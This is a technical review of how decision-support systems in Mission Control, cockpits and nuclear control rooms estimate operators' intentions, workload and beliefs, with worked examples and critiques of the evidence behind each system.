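In principle the software should compare every possible screen, but 20 optional items allow more than a million combinations. Horvitz and Barry therefore suggest shortcuts, such as comparing a standard screen with the same screen plus one ready-made block of data. Another is to value each item as if it were the only one hidden, which undervalues readings that support each other. Suppose both helium sensors read low and halting is the best action whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 40 per cent. Hiding either reading leaves the probability at 50 per cent, so each appears to be worth nothing, but hiding both would reduce it to 1 per cent and change the decision.

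### What the same reading is worth to a particular user

Both measures assume that the person at the console draws the right conclusion from whatever is on the screen. The third measure, the *expected value of displayed information*, drops this assumption. It replaces the ideal action with the probability that this user will take each possible action:

EVDI = Σ P(a | E + e) · V(a, t(E + e)) − Σ P(a | E) · V(a, t(E))

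The user model supplies the probabilities of the actions, while the gold-standard model still supplies their values.

In an example with invented numbers, all the available data together point to a failing engine, so halting the burn is worth 80 and continuing it is worth 20. Reading an extra block of data lowers the value of either action by 6. If an ideal decision maker would continue without the extra block and halt with it, EVRI is 60 and NEVRI is 54. If they would halt either way, EVRI is 0 and NEVRI is −6.

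Without the data, a novice halts with probability 0.3, so the expected value is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38. With the data, the novice halts with probability 0.9, and the expected value rises to 74, or 68 after subtracting a penalty of 6 for reading. The table compares the novice with an expert and with a controller who is convinced that a sensor has failed.

| User | Probability of halting without the data | Probability of halting with the data | Value without the data | Value with the data, less reading cost | EVDI |
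|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.30 | 0.90 | 38 | 68 | +30 |
| Expert | 0.95 | 0.99 | 77 | 73.4 | −3.6 |
| Controller who blames a sensor | 0.30 | 0.35 | 38 | 35 | −3 |

The software should show the data to the novice but not to the expert. The controller who blames a sensor is as likely as the novice to make the wrong decision, but more readings from that sensor would hardly change this. Evidence that the sensor works might change the controller's decision. If that evidence raised the probability of halting from 0.3 to 0.8 and took as long to read as the data, showing it would be worth 24. EVDI can therefore account for a wrong diagnosis, as long as the user model includes it.

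In this example, the choice also depends on urgency and on uncertainty about the user. If the situation became so urgent that the penalty for reading rose from 6 to 40, even the novice would do better without the extra data. If it is unclear whether the user is the novice or the expert, the software should show the data whenever the probability of a novice exceeds about 11 per cent, because the penalty is 30 for wrongly withholding the data and only 3.6 for wrongly showing it.

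The more serious risk is an error in the gold-standard model. If continuing were really worth 80 and halting 20, showing the data would lower the novice's expected result from 62 to 20.

EVDI can be negative even for an accurate reading. At Three Mile Island, the rising pressurizer level led the crew to cut the injection, so this reading would have had a negative EVDI under a good model of that crew. Vista kept all its data available on request and, unlike some later systems, never altered a reading to correct someone's belief.

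People may also draw conclusions from which items a display shows. A controller who knows that a panel grows when Vista suspects a fault learns something from its size alone. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare "sophisticated" users, who consider why the software chose certain items, with "naive" users, who take the items at face value. They prove that a selection rule designed for sophisticated users can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and recommend designing for naive users. In their simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, ten features chosen separately for each home led to better estimates than all 43. The decision makers were mathematical models, so the cause wasn't fatigue or confusion; some of the extra features pushed the estimates in the wrong direction.

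### Pruning an expert's network to model a trainee

To calculate EVDI, the Vista team needed to know how controllers at different stages of training would interpret the same data. They asked trainers of propulsion controllers to build Bayesian networks of their trainees' beliefs. The trainers found it easiest to start with the gold-standard network, delete the distinctions and connections that trainees didn't yet know about, and reassess the remaining probabilities. The pruned network estimates how probable a trainee would consider each fault, given the data on the screen.

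In the invented helium example, a trainer might delete the possibility of sensor failure. One low reading would then make a leak certain in the pruned network, compared with 50 per cent in the expert network. The pruned network also could not account for two sensors that disagree, because it treats every reading as correct. A real trainee would still have some explanation for the disagreement, so trainers have to add the trainee's own explanations as well as remove the expert's.

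This approach uses the first of the two formulas for belief, which predicts how a person updates on displayed evidence, and doesn't infer beliefs from the person's actions. The networks therefore describe a typical trainee at a given level, and two trainees at the same level get the same model even if one has just formed a wrong diagnosis. Horvitz and Barry write that the team tested the networks and found they behaved like users at some level of training, but they don't give figures for how closely the two matched.

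### From beliefs to actions

A network of beliefs gives the probability that a trainee suspects a failed engine, but calculating EVDI requires the probability that the trainee halts the burn. Predicting actions from beliefs was the weakest part of the method. Horvitz and Barry asked experts how the preferences of inexperienced controllers differed from those of experienced ones, and tried two ways of combining preferences with beliefs. The first assumes that trainees always choose the action with the highest expected utility, given their own beliefs and preferences. The second assumes only that they are more likely to choose an action the higher its expected utility is to them. They warn that people may not combine their beliefs and preferences coherently, and call for studies of how users behave.

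The choice of rule can determine whether the data appears on the screen. Suppose a trainee prefers to halt once engine failure seems more likely than not, and the extra data raises the probability they assign to failure from 45 to 55 per cent. Under the first rule, the trainee switches from certainly continuing to certainly halting, and with the earlier values EVDI is 60 − 6 = 54. Under the second, the probability of halting might rise only from 0.46 to 0.54, which makes EVDI 4.8 − 6 = −1.2. Even a perfectly accurate model of the trainee's beliefs would not be enough to determine which value is right.

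### What Mission Control used

Vista-II went into service at Mission Control in 1993. It read live data from the Shuttle, ranked possible faults by probability and ranked actions by expected utility. When it detected a possible fault, it could replace a summary with a more detailed panel, using preset thresholds rather than any of the three measures. Controllers could override its choices.

By 1995 the team had built EVRI into a prototype of Vista-III, which coloured the most valuable readings. They expected NASA to certify it within a year. Horvitz and Barry preferred EVRI for live monitoring because only experts made decisions there. They thought EVDI, which required much more modelling work, was better suited to training.

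The designers' reason for leaving the belief model out of live monitoring is open to question. Experience makes a wrong diagnosis less likely but doesn't rule it out. A display that assumed the operators at Three Mile Island would interpret the readings correctly would have missed their mistake, and so would a model of a typical trainee. To catch it, the designers would have needed to represent the particular false belief an expert might hold.

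The evidence that Vista helped its users is mainly their reactions to it. Flight controllers reviewed the first prototype enthusiastically, and Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees who saw later versions were also enthusiastic. Barry and colleagues report that the probabilities and utilities worked very well in tests. None of these authors reports a controlled comparison of controllers' decisions with and without the displays Vista selected.

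Such a comparison matters because, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, an explanation computed from data a person already has, including the AI's prediction, cannot improve an ideal reasoner's decisions. It can help only because people fall short of that ideal, which is also why EVDI and EVRI differ. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore distinguish the most that people could gain by using the data better from the measured effect of giving them an explanation. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding explanations brought no significant improvement.

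### Later work on when to show information

Horvitz next moved from Bayesian user models for Mission Control to ones for office software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that inferred what spreadsheet users needed from behaviour such as searching through menus, pausing or undoing an action. In a preliminary study, experts in another room watched users' screens and typed advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system. When the experts misjudged what someone wanted, the user often tried the suggested feature anyway. The experts took this as confirmation and gave more bad advice. A system that models an operator could make the same mistake if it treats the operator's response to a misplaced hint as evidence for its model. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began their advice with phrases such as "if you are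 trying to do x". Microsoft used a derivative of Lumière for the Office Assistant in Office 97.

Reading time, which Horvitz and Barry treated as known, turned out to be difficult to predict. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues (2023) studied when an AI coding assistant should interrupt a programmer with suggested code. Ideally it would do so only when the suggestion saves more time than it takes to check. Their best model of checking time explained only 13 per cent of the variation, so they relied on the probability that the programmer would accept the suggestion. In data from 535 programmers, they could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, 95 per cent of which the programmers would have rejected. Acceptance was easier to predict with information about the programmer's state of mind. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers labelled what they had been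 doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking code, and these labels raised the accuracy of the predictions from 62 to 84 per cent.

Another option is to measure people's decisions instead of modelling their beliefs. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) compare people's error rates on similar cases with and without an AI's advice, and show the advice where it reduces errors most. On existing data, always showing the advice raised accuracy in classifying noisy images from about 77 to 85 per cent, but lowered accuracy in spotting fraudulent emails from about 79 to 76 per cent. They then ran two experiments with 545 people, comparing their method with letting participants decide when to ask for advice. Participants classified images more accurately with the method (80 per cent against 77), but it made no significant difference on emails. On the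 emails for which the method recommended advice, participants followed the advice 96 per cent of the time when they had asked for it and 85 per cent when it appeared automatically.

This method avoids the difficult step from beliefs to actions, but it needs many past decisions on similar cases, and emergencies in control rooms are rare. It also estimates the effect of advice on an average person, so two operators looking at the same readings would get the same display even if only one had the wrong diagnosis.

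## Cockpit assistants that infer what pilots intend

Cockpit assistants watch the crew on board instead of predicting what an average person would do. They compare the pilots' actions with a model of the tasks the flight requires. When the two differ, the software must determine whether the pilots have made a mistake or changed their plan. Researchers call this *intent inference*. They have tested it with trained pilots, often under time pressure, and have flown some assistants on real aircraft. These assistants estimate what a pilot is trying to do, or how busy the pilot is, but hardly ever what the pilot thinks is happening. They mostly give warnings and suggest actions, and explain little.

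### Forty-two seconds in a Boeing 757

Callantine's *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data* describes NASA's Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS). Its task model divides the job of flying the aircraft into smaller and smaller activities, down to single actions such as turning a knob. Each activity has conditions under which the crew should preferably perform it. CATS predicts an action when the state of the aircraft and the instructions from air traffic control meet the conditions of that action and of every larger activity it belongs to.

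Callantine ran CATS on data from a test flight of NASA's Boeing 757 research aircraft. The aircraft was flying level at 12,000 feet when controllers cleared it to climb to 16,000. The crew could climb using the VNAV autopilot mode, the preferred one in the task model, or the "flight level change" mode. VNAV doesn't engage until the crew have set a new target altitude.

1. CATS predicts that the crew will turn the altitude knob to 16,000.
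2. A pilot presses the VNAV switch instead. CATS did not predict this, so it waits for more data.
3. The aircraft stays at 12,000 feet. According to the model, pressing the switch should have engaged VNAV, so CATS flags the press as an error.
4. A pilot starts turning the altitude knob. The value is still wrong, but CATS raises no error because the pilot hasn't finished.
5. One pilot presses VNAV again, too early, while the other is still turning the knob. The knob then reaches 16,000, as predicted.
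6. A pilot presses the switch for flight level change. CATS now expects VNAV, so it waits again.
7. A pilot presses the same switch a second time, and the mode engages. CATS accepts both presses as a correct alternative. By now it has also flagged the second VNAV press as an error.
8. The aircraft starts to climb. The crew press VNAV, which engages as predicted.

All this took about 42 seconds. The errors were harmless, and Callantine notes that it would be unreasonable to hold test pilots to strict procedures. The example shows that the method can work on real flight data, but it doesn't show how often the method would miss errors or raise false alarms.

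CATS evaluates an unexpected action by how the aircraft responds, which assumes that the aircraft is working properly. If the VNAV switch had been broken, a correct press would have looked like a mistake. This is a serious weakness in an emergency, when equipment is often faulty.

CATS also doesn't infer why the pilot pressed VNAV too early. The pilot may have reached for the wrong control, may not have known that the altitude had to be set first, or may have thought that the other pilot had already set it. In the task model, the condition for pressing VNAV is that the target altitude is correct. A system could use that condition to infer that the pilot might believe the altitude is already correct, but CATS uses it only to predict actions.

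### Error or change of plan

The designers of two German assistants, CASSY and the military CAMA (Crew Assistant Military Aircraft), took into account that pilots sometimes have good reason to abandon a plan. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports successful tests of CASSY on a research aircraft belonging to DLR, the German Aerospace Center.

Lenz and Onken (2000), in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, explain what CAMA does when a pilot deviates from expected behaviour. It has one model of how pilots should fly according to handbooks and regulations, and another of how the individual pilot tends to fly. When the pilot departs from both, CAMA considers the goals of the mission and the flight plan to judge whether the deviation is an error or intentional. If it classifies the deviation as an error, it warns the pilot and proposes a correction.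 If it classifies the deviation as intentional, it changes its own plan to match, so the pilot doesn't have to enter the change.

Suppose a pilot turns 20 degrees off the planned route. If the weather data show a storm ahead, the turn serves the goal of a safe flight, and an assistant of this kind would plan a new route. If it can find no reason for the turn, it would tell the pilot to go back. But the pilot may have misread the weather display and be avoiding a storm that isn't there. To the pilot, a warning to return would then seem to direct the aircraft into the storm, while a new plan would leave the false belief uncorrected. Neither response includes the information the pilot needs, which is that the original route is clear.

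In November 1997 and May 1998, ten German Air Force transport pilots tested CAMA in a simulator. Each flew a full mission three times, including a low-level flight past missile sites to drop cargo. The researchers added bad weather, other aircraft and changes of destination. On seven-point scales, the pilots rated CAMA as improving safety, efficiency and their chances of survival. The team flew CAMA on DLR's research aircraft in March 2000.

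Lenz and Onken don't report how often CAMA classified deviations correctly. If it classifies an intentional deviation as an error, it gives the pilot an unnecessary warning, but if it classifies an error as intentional, it adapts its plan to the error and doesn't warn the pilot.

### Recognising a task from a sequence of actions

The European project A-PiMod, which ran from 2013 to 2016, recognised pilots' intentions with a *hidden Markov model*. This is a statistical model in which a state that nobody can observe directly, here the pilot's current task, changes over time and produces visible actions. It needs to know how likely each task is to follow each other task, and how likely each task is to produce each action. With every new action, it updates its estimate:

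P(task now | all actions) ∝ P(latest action | task now) × Σ P(task now | previous task) · P(previous task | earlier actions)

The sum over all possible previous tasks gives the probability of each current task before the model accounts for the latest action.

In an example with invented numbers, the sum gives 90 per cent for "monitor the instruments", 6 per cent for "change altitude" and 4 per cent for "set up the approach". The pilot then turns the altitude knob. The probability of a pilot doing this is 0.001 when monitoring the instruments, 0.8 when changing altitude and 0.1 when setting up the approach. The estimate for "change altitude" therefore rises from 6 to 91 per cent.

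The developers recorded six professional crews flying descents and approaches of about 15 minutes in a simulator. An expert labelled the eight tasks in the recordings. In the two recordings kept for testing, the model's most probable task differed from the expert's label 0.69 per cent of the time. The developers attribute this accuracy partly to how closely each task was tied to particular controls, and expect more complex tasks to be harder to identify.

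If a pilot mishears a clearance and dials in the wrong altitude, the model would correctly identify the task as changing altitude but would not detect the pilot's false belief about the clearance.

A-PiMod also estimated situation awareness, but not by asking what the pilot understood. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, published in the European Commission's database of research projects, explains that the software compared the tasks a pilot should be doing with those the pilot seemed to intend. The calculation follows a measure of similarity by the psychologist Amos Tversky:

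similarity = shared / (shared + α · only assigned + β · only intended)

Each term counts tasks, and α and β weight the mismatches. Suppose a pilot should be changing altitude and setting the flaps, but is changing altitude and heading. If both weights are one, the score is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or one third.

This score can be high even when the pilot's understanding is badly wrong. The pilots at Kegworth had to shut down an engine and intended to. Software that recorded the task simply as "shut down engine" would have given them the highest score for shutting down the healthy one.

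Thirteen pilots took part in A-PiMod's two rounds of evaluation, and the project estimated that its approach would reduce the rate of fatal accidents by 43 per cent. According to CORDIS, this forecast comes from a risk model combined with structured feedback, and mostly concerns the concept rather than the software the team built.

### Help that increases with the danger

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University in Munich built an assistant for military helicopter crews who also direct several drones from the cockpit. Brand and Schulte (2021) call it an "associate system" in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*. The system infers what each pilot is doing from their use of the controls, gaze and speech, and compares this with the tasks the mission requires. It also stores how much each task demands of a pilot's sight, hearing, thinking, hands and voice, so it can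 predict when a combination of tasks will overload the pilot.

The associate looks for neglected tasks, upcoming peaks in workload and sudden events such as a system failure. It does nothing if the crew are already dealing with the problem. If they aren't but have the capacity to, it sends a message to draw their attention to the problem. If dealing with the problem would overload them, it makes the task easier, for example by offering a button that carries out a proposed solution. It takes over the task only when the crew can't manage it and the risk is high.

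In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot had not completed the after-takeoff checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate detected from the pilot's gaze that the pilot was trying to locate the helicopter on the map while flying a difficult takeoff. Both tasks relied heavily on vision, so the associate predicted that the pilot would be overloaded and took over the checklist. The pilot rated the intervention six out of seven for supportiveness.

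Brand and Schulte examined 45 interventions with the crews. The pilots felt supported in 84 per cent of them and found 87 per cent useful. They considered the type of help appropriate in 93 per cent of cases, but clearly understood which type it was in only 78 per cent. The study had no comparison flights without the associate, so these ratings don't show how much it improved the crews' performance. Brand and Schulte do report that the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown.

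### One action with three possible causes

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice probably blocked one of the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched from "Normal Law", in which the computer prevents a stall, to a mode without that protection. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose aggressively.

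Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, argues that the only explanation is that the pilot mistakenly believed the aircraft was still in Normal Law. That is too strong, because the same input could have other causes. The pilot might have pulled harder than intended, which would be a slip, or might have decided to climb, which would be a new intention. An assistant that sees only the movement of the controls can't tell these apart, but each calls for a different message:

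- After a slip, "nose too high" is enough, because the pilot already wants to correct it.
- A pilot who wants to climb needs to know why the aircraft can't do so safely.
- A pilot who is relying on Normal Law needs to know that the stall protection is off.

The action itself reveals little about its cause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a slip, an intention to climb and a false belief about the mode are equally likely beforehand, and would produce the nose-up input with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Seeing the input changes the estimates only to 29, 35 and 35 per cent. Now suppose the assistant gives a simple warning and the pilot keeps pulling. If the probabilities of that response are 0.05, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively, the estimates become 3, 45 and 52 per cent. A slip is now very unlikely, but the other two estimates are too close to settle which explanation the assistant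 should give, and the warning has used up some of the time available.

Ahrenbach proposes a logic for inferring what the pilot doesn't know. It gives every action a safety condition, which must hold for the action to be safe, and assumes that pilots act only when they believe the action is safe. It follows that:

pilot does a, and safe(a) is false ⇒ the pilot does not know that safe(a) is false

The condition for the nose-up input is that the aircraft is in Normal Law and all the speed readings agree on a normal cruising speed, but neither was true. Ahrenbach checked the argument with Coq, a program that verifies proofs, and suggests a cockpit monitor that would dim less important information until the pilot corrected the input.

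This comes closer to inferring a belief than the other systems do. But the proof depends on the assumption about pilots, which rules out slips and cases where a pilot knows an action is dangerous but thinks the alternatives are worse. Even when the assumption holds, the logic doesn't show whether the pilot overlooked a reading, misunderstood it or thought it was false.

### When the intention is enough

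Designers of these assistants can reply that the assistant often doesn't need to know what the pilot believes. Brand and Schulte argue that an assistant has to know the crew's tasks to correct errors like the ones they observed, and their landing gear example shows why knowing the tasks may be enough. The pilot may have forgotten the gear, thought it was already down or expected a colleague to lower it. The assistant should lower the gear in all three cases, and in the last seconds before touchdown it has no time to explain. In the terms used for Vista, information about the pilot's belief has no value if it wouldn't change what the assistant does.

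This reply is convincing when a pilot has omitted a step, because the remedy is usually to perform it. It is weaker when the pilot has evidence for the false belief. Ahrenbach describes the crash of Copa Airlines flight 201 in Panama in 1992. Because of faulty wiring in an instrument, the captain believed the aircraft was banking to the left and rolled it 80 degrees to the right. The aircraft went into a steep dive and everyone on board died. An assistant could have recognised the roll as dangerous without knowing the captain's belief. But a warning to roll back to the left would have contradicted the instrument the captain trusted. A message that this instrument disagreed with the backup would have addressed the reason for the error.

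### The European trials of 2025

In 2025, two projects funded through SESAR 3, a European partnership for air traffic research, tested new cockpit assistants to prepare for flights with only one pilot at the controls. One project, DARWIN, aims to replace "the second pair of eyes" that checks the pilot's actions, according to SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's *DARWIN*. A co-pilot's ability to ask why the pilot is doing something is harder to replace.

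DARWIN estimates the pilot's condition and workload. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes one monitor that detects drowsiness, sleep and obvious incapacitation, and another that estimates the current workload and predicts it along the planned route. Neither monitor estimates what the pilot believes about the flight, so neither would flag an alert pilot who had a manageable workload but a wrong diagnosis.

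In May 2025, the project made four flights with four test pilots near Gorizia, Italy, in a four-seat light aircraft. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes how the pilots acted out medical emergencies. When a pilot pretended to be drowsy, the assistant issued alerts in several stages and took over tasks, and when a pilot pretended to be incapacitated, it began an automatic emergency landing. It also helped with a sick passenger, for instance by suggesting a diversion. DLR's *DARWIN* concludes that the flights confirmed the assistant's ability to reduce workload and improve situation awareness, but gives no figures. Four flights are too few to measure either effect reliably, and the staged emergencies did not test whether the assistant could correct a wrong diagnosis.

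In June and July 2025, 19 commercial pilots tried DARWIN's task display in a simulator. The display shows which tasks are due and whether the pilot or the automation should do them. DLR (2025) compared two versions. In one, pilots had to approve changes and could choose between several solutions. The other reassigned tasks automatically and recommended a single solution. Each pilot flew four situations with and without the display. DLR reports the initial results only in general terms, saying that the display can support a pilot flying alone.

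The other project, JARVIS, tested an assistant called AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. The pilots flew three simulated situations, each with and without the assistant. DLR (2025) recorded their gaze, decisions, workload and understanding of the situation, and asked how much they trusted the assistant. The researchers were still evaluating the data in November 2025, and CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation* gives mid-2026 as the target for evidence of the project's benefits.

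The published aims of JARVIS don't include modelling pilots' beliefs either, but one of AIR-DA's functions could provide evidence of what pilots believe. During taxiing and take-off, it follows the pilot's radio exchanges with air traffic control. Pilots repeat important instructions back to the controller, so a wrong altitude or runway in the reply shows directly that the pilot has misunderstood. An assistant that compared the reply with the instruction could correct the false belief before the pilot acted on it, by repeating what the controller said.

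## Measuring what control-room operators know in simulators

Control-room operators reveal their beliefs less directly than a pilot who reads back the wrong altitude. The clues include what they say to one another, what equipment they send colleagues to check, which displays they open and which alarms they acknowledge. In a simulator, researchers can also record operators' skin conductance and gaze, or pause the exercise and ask them what they think is happening. Because the researchers programmed the fault, they can check whether an operator's diagnosis is right. In such studies, some licensed operators held a wrong diagnosis during a realistic emergency, but the researchers did not use their measurements to tailor explanations to the operators' beliefs.

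### Five crews and a hidden leak

Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-analysed 2014 recordings of five licensed crews in a nuclear simulator at Halden, Norway. Each crew faced two emergencies in which following the written procedures was not enough.

In the first scenario, one of the plant's three steam generators, generator 2, began to leak after 12 minutes. Generator 3 began to leak after 20 minutes, and by 40 minutes one of its tubes had ruptured completely. The crew had to isolate both generators to avoid releasing radioactive material. The larger leak hid the smaller one, because radiation from a large rupture can raise the readings at neighbouring generators, an effect operators call "shine".

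All five crews formed a hypothesis early, although the procedures didn't require one. Three continued to act as if only one generator was leaking at a time. Some crews first attributed the readings from generator 3 to shine, and later those from generator 2, so they had changed their minds about which generator was leaking but still assumed that only one was.

Crews 1 and 2 sent a field operator to take samples from generator 2 but never asked for the results. In crew 4, two members suggested testing generator 2, but the unit supervisor disagreed and the crew dropped the idea. A system modelling that crew would have had to track at least two conflicting beliefs. Crew 5 spoke of the "ruptured steam generator or generators", asked about generator 2, followed up and isolated it. An expert's ratings of the crews' performance, out of five, averaged 4.7 for crew 5 and 2.7 for crew 4.

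Crew 3 also failed to follow up, but an experimenter playing the field operator decided to call and report radiation in both generators. This single piece of new evidence was enough for the crew to promptly begin isolating generator 2. The call was the study's nearest equivalent to a system correcting a wrong diagnosis, but it also makes crew 3's result hard to compare with the others.

In the second emergency, nobody could isolate the leaks, but the best crews still searched for them. Crew 2 searched and got the highest score, 4.0. Crew 5 also searched but scored only 2.5 because it made mistakes in trying to isolate one leak and in cooling the plant. Poor performance is therefore not a reliable sign of a wrong diagnosis.

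Andersen and colleagues attribute the crews' errors partly to two biases, confirmation bias and misapplied expertise. In confirmation bias, operators kept an early hypothesis and looked mainly for evidence that supported it. In misapplied expertise, they relied on habits from their home plants, which differed from the simulated one. To identify these biases, the first author started from the expert's time-stamped comments and replayed the recordings from about a minute before each important event to a minute after. The first author then sorted the behaviour into categories and compared crews with high, medium and low scores.

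The method is exploratory, and the analyst knew the right answer. Shine was a plausible explanation that the procedures allowed, and the pressure in generator 2 stayed steady for long periods, so the fact that crews kept the one-leak hypothesis doesn't prove they were biased. The evidence that they misapplied their expertise is even weaker, because nobody observed the same crews in their home plants.

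The symptom-based procedures that followed Three Mile Island may discourage operators from looking for a diagnosis, because they don't require one. In the study's first emergency, every crew made some effort to get samples, but all except crew 5 gave up after entering the emergency procedures. Andersen and colleagues suggest designing procedures to counter this, and cite evidence that prompting people to consider the opposite of their current view can reduce confirmation bias.

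### Predicting a correct response to an alarm

In the Halden analysis, a person identified the crews' diagnoses afterwards, largely from what the crews said. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used software to estimate the probability that a person would handle an alarm successfully, rather than the person's diagnosis. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87 of them. Participants faced three scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the hardest, they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms.

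Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had used eye-tracking and smartwatch data from 47 participants in a study with a similar simulator. Amazu and colleagues left physiological signals out of their predictions. They used the simulator's logs, which recorded such things as response times, the number of alarms, how many alarms a participant acknowledged and how many displays they opened. Their best model was a Bayesian network that calculates:

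P(failure | log) ∝ P(failure) × Π P(xᵢ | failure, one related entry)

Each xᵢ is an entry in the log, and Π means that the model multiplies the probabilities for all the entries. Each entry can depend on one other entry, so the model can represent links such as the one between the number of alarms and the number acknowledged.

The model was right 89.5 per cent of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, because participants succeeded in that share of the test cases. The model detected 78 per cent of the failures, and 84 per cent of its failure predictions were correct. The most informative inputs were the number of alarms and the choice of scenario, which both reflect the state of the plant more than what the participant was thinking. Most of the counts also covered the whole scenario, so the test shows that the model can classify completed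 attempts, but not that it can warn of a failure in time.

In a second model, a logistic regression, opening more displays was associated with fewer failures. This fits crew 5's wide search for information at Halden, but a count of displays doesn't show whether an operator was testing a hypothesis or looking for support for it.

Abbas and colleagues propose that a system should intervene when it predicts that the operator is likely to fail, and might ask for permission to take control. A probability of failure may be enough to decide when to intervene, but not to choose an explanation, because an operator who has the wrong diagnosis needs different information from one who has the right diagnosis but is acting too slowly.

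### A running estimate of awareness

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) estimates how an operator's situation awareness changes during an accident. The team started with 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021. Five experts reviewed each report and rated 11 factors, including training, teamwork, available time and stress. The team chose reports that mentioned errors of perception or comprehension, so the data contain no cases of good awareness for comparison.

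These ratings helped the team build a dynamic Bayesian network, in which some variables change from one time step to the next. Training, procedures and display quality stay fixed during an accident. Stress and attention vary, and the model updates its estimates of them from skin conductance and pupil size. It combines all the factors into the probability that the operator has adequate situation awareness. The strengths of the connections are based on experts' judgements of how much each factor matters.

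In the simulator test, 33 licensed operators and eight other people with simulator training spent about 25 minutes dealing with a ruptured steam generator tube. The model's estimate fell only slightly, from 0.778 to 0.762. At four points, it was within about 2 per cent of the participants' scores on questions about the state of the plant. This is weak evidence for the model, because a constant estimate of 0.768, the model's own average, would have been just as close overall. Chen and colleagues describe only two pauses for questions, so the source of the other two scores is unclear.

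They also found no statistically significant difference between the model's estimates and the participants' later ratings of their own awareness (p = 0.385). The test used only 14 values, so this result doesn't establish that the two agree. The published comparison gives one figure for each point in the accident, so it doesn't show whether the model captures differences between operators.

The questionnaire for the first pause comes closer than the model to capturing the operator's diagnosis. One of its 18 questions asks which type of accident the operator suspects, with four types and "uncertain" as the options. But the score is the proportion of correct answers, so an operator who gets only the accident type wrong scores higher (94 per cent) than one who identifies the accident but gets two other questions wrong (89 per cent). The score also doesn't distinguish an operator who is unsure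 of the accident type from one who is confidently wrong.

### Confidently wrong or confidently right

Twenty-five minutes into the first Halden emergency, one operator could be sure that only generator 3 is leaking while another is sure that generators 2 and 3 both are. Both could be calm, attentive and quick to acknowledge alarms. If they had the same training and working conditions, Chen and colleagues' model would rate their awareness equally. Amazu and colleagues' model would give them the same chance of success until their actions led to different log entries.

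Bayes' rule, written as a ratio, explains why such signals help so little:

P(wrong | signal) / P(right | signal) = [P(signal | wrong) / P(signal | right)] × [P(wrong) / P(right)]

Suppose one in five confident operators is wrong. If wrong and correct operators both have a 0.8 probability of a low stress reading, that reading leaves the estimated chance that a confident operator is wrong at 20 per cent. If the probability is 0.7 for wrong operators and still 0.8 for correct ones, the estimate falls only to 18 per cent.

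An operator's belief can also become false because the plant changes. A crew that thought only generator 2 was leaking was right after 15 minutes and wrong after 21.

Actions that depend on the diagnosis, such as throttling the injection at Three Mile Island, are better evidence of what a crew believes. Isolating only generator 3 would suggest that the crew believed there was only one leak. The system would still have to detect the leak in generator 2, which the control-room instruments barely revealed. Until someone took a sample, the system could reasonably advise the crew to check generator 2, but not tell them that their diagnosis was wrong.

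For their household robot, Kolb and colleagues use a better test of how well a system estimates a person's beliefs. In simulation, they separately measure the errors in the robot's map, the person's beliefs, and the robot's estimate of those beliefs. Researchers could run a similar test in a control room by asking operators at each pause how probable they consider each fault, then comparing their answers with the true fault and with the system's estimate of those answers.

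An operator could also tell the system what they suspect. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that lists several possible diagnoses with the system's confidence in each. When the operator selects one, the display updates to match. The design has no model of the operator's beliefs. The selection would be a clue to them, but an ambiguous one, because an operator might select a diagnosis to rule it out. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators.

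### Explanations adapted to trust and stress

*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting explanations to the operator's state of mind, but not to the operator's diagnosis of the situation. The system would infer workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heart signals, gaze, facial expression and voice. It would combine these with a score for the AI's recent performance to classify the operator's trust in the AI as low, medium or high. It would then adjust the timing, length, detail and format of its explanations. For example, a stressed operator directing a search-and-rescue drone might hear only that the path is clear and the system is highly certain. The system would offer detailed maps once the operator's workload fell.

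The classification uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, a stress level of 0.65 counts as half "medium" and half "high". Under one rule, high workload implies low trust. Under another, low stress, positive emotion and good AI performance together imply high trust. An operator who is busy but calm and cheerful could satisfy both rules when the AI is performing well, and the result would depend on how the system weighs them.

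A third rule infers high trust when workload and stress are low and emotion is neutral. It would infer high trust in an operator who is calm because they are sure of a wrong diagnosis, even if they are ignoring the AI's advice. The system would also shorten its explanations for stressed operators, which may remove information they need. At Three Mile Island, a brief instruction to restore injection would have left out why the rising water level was misleading.

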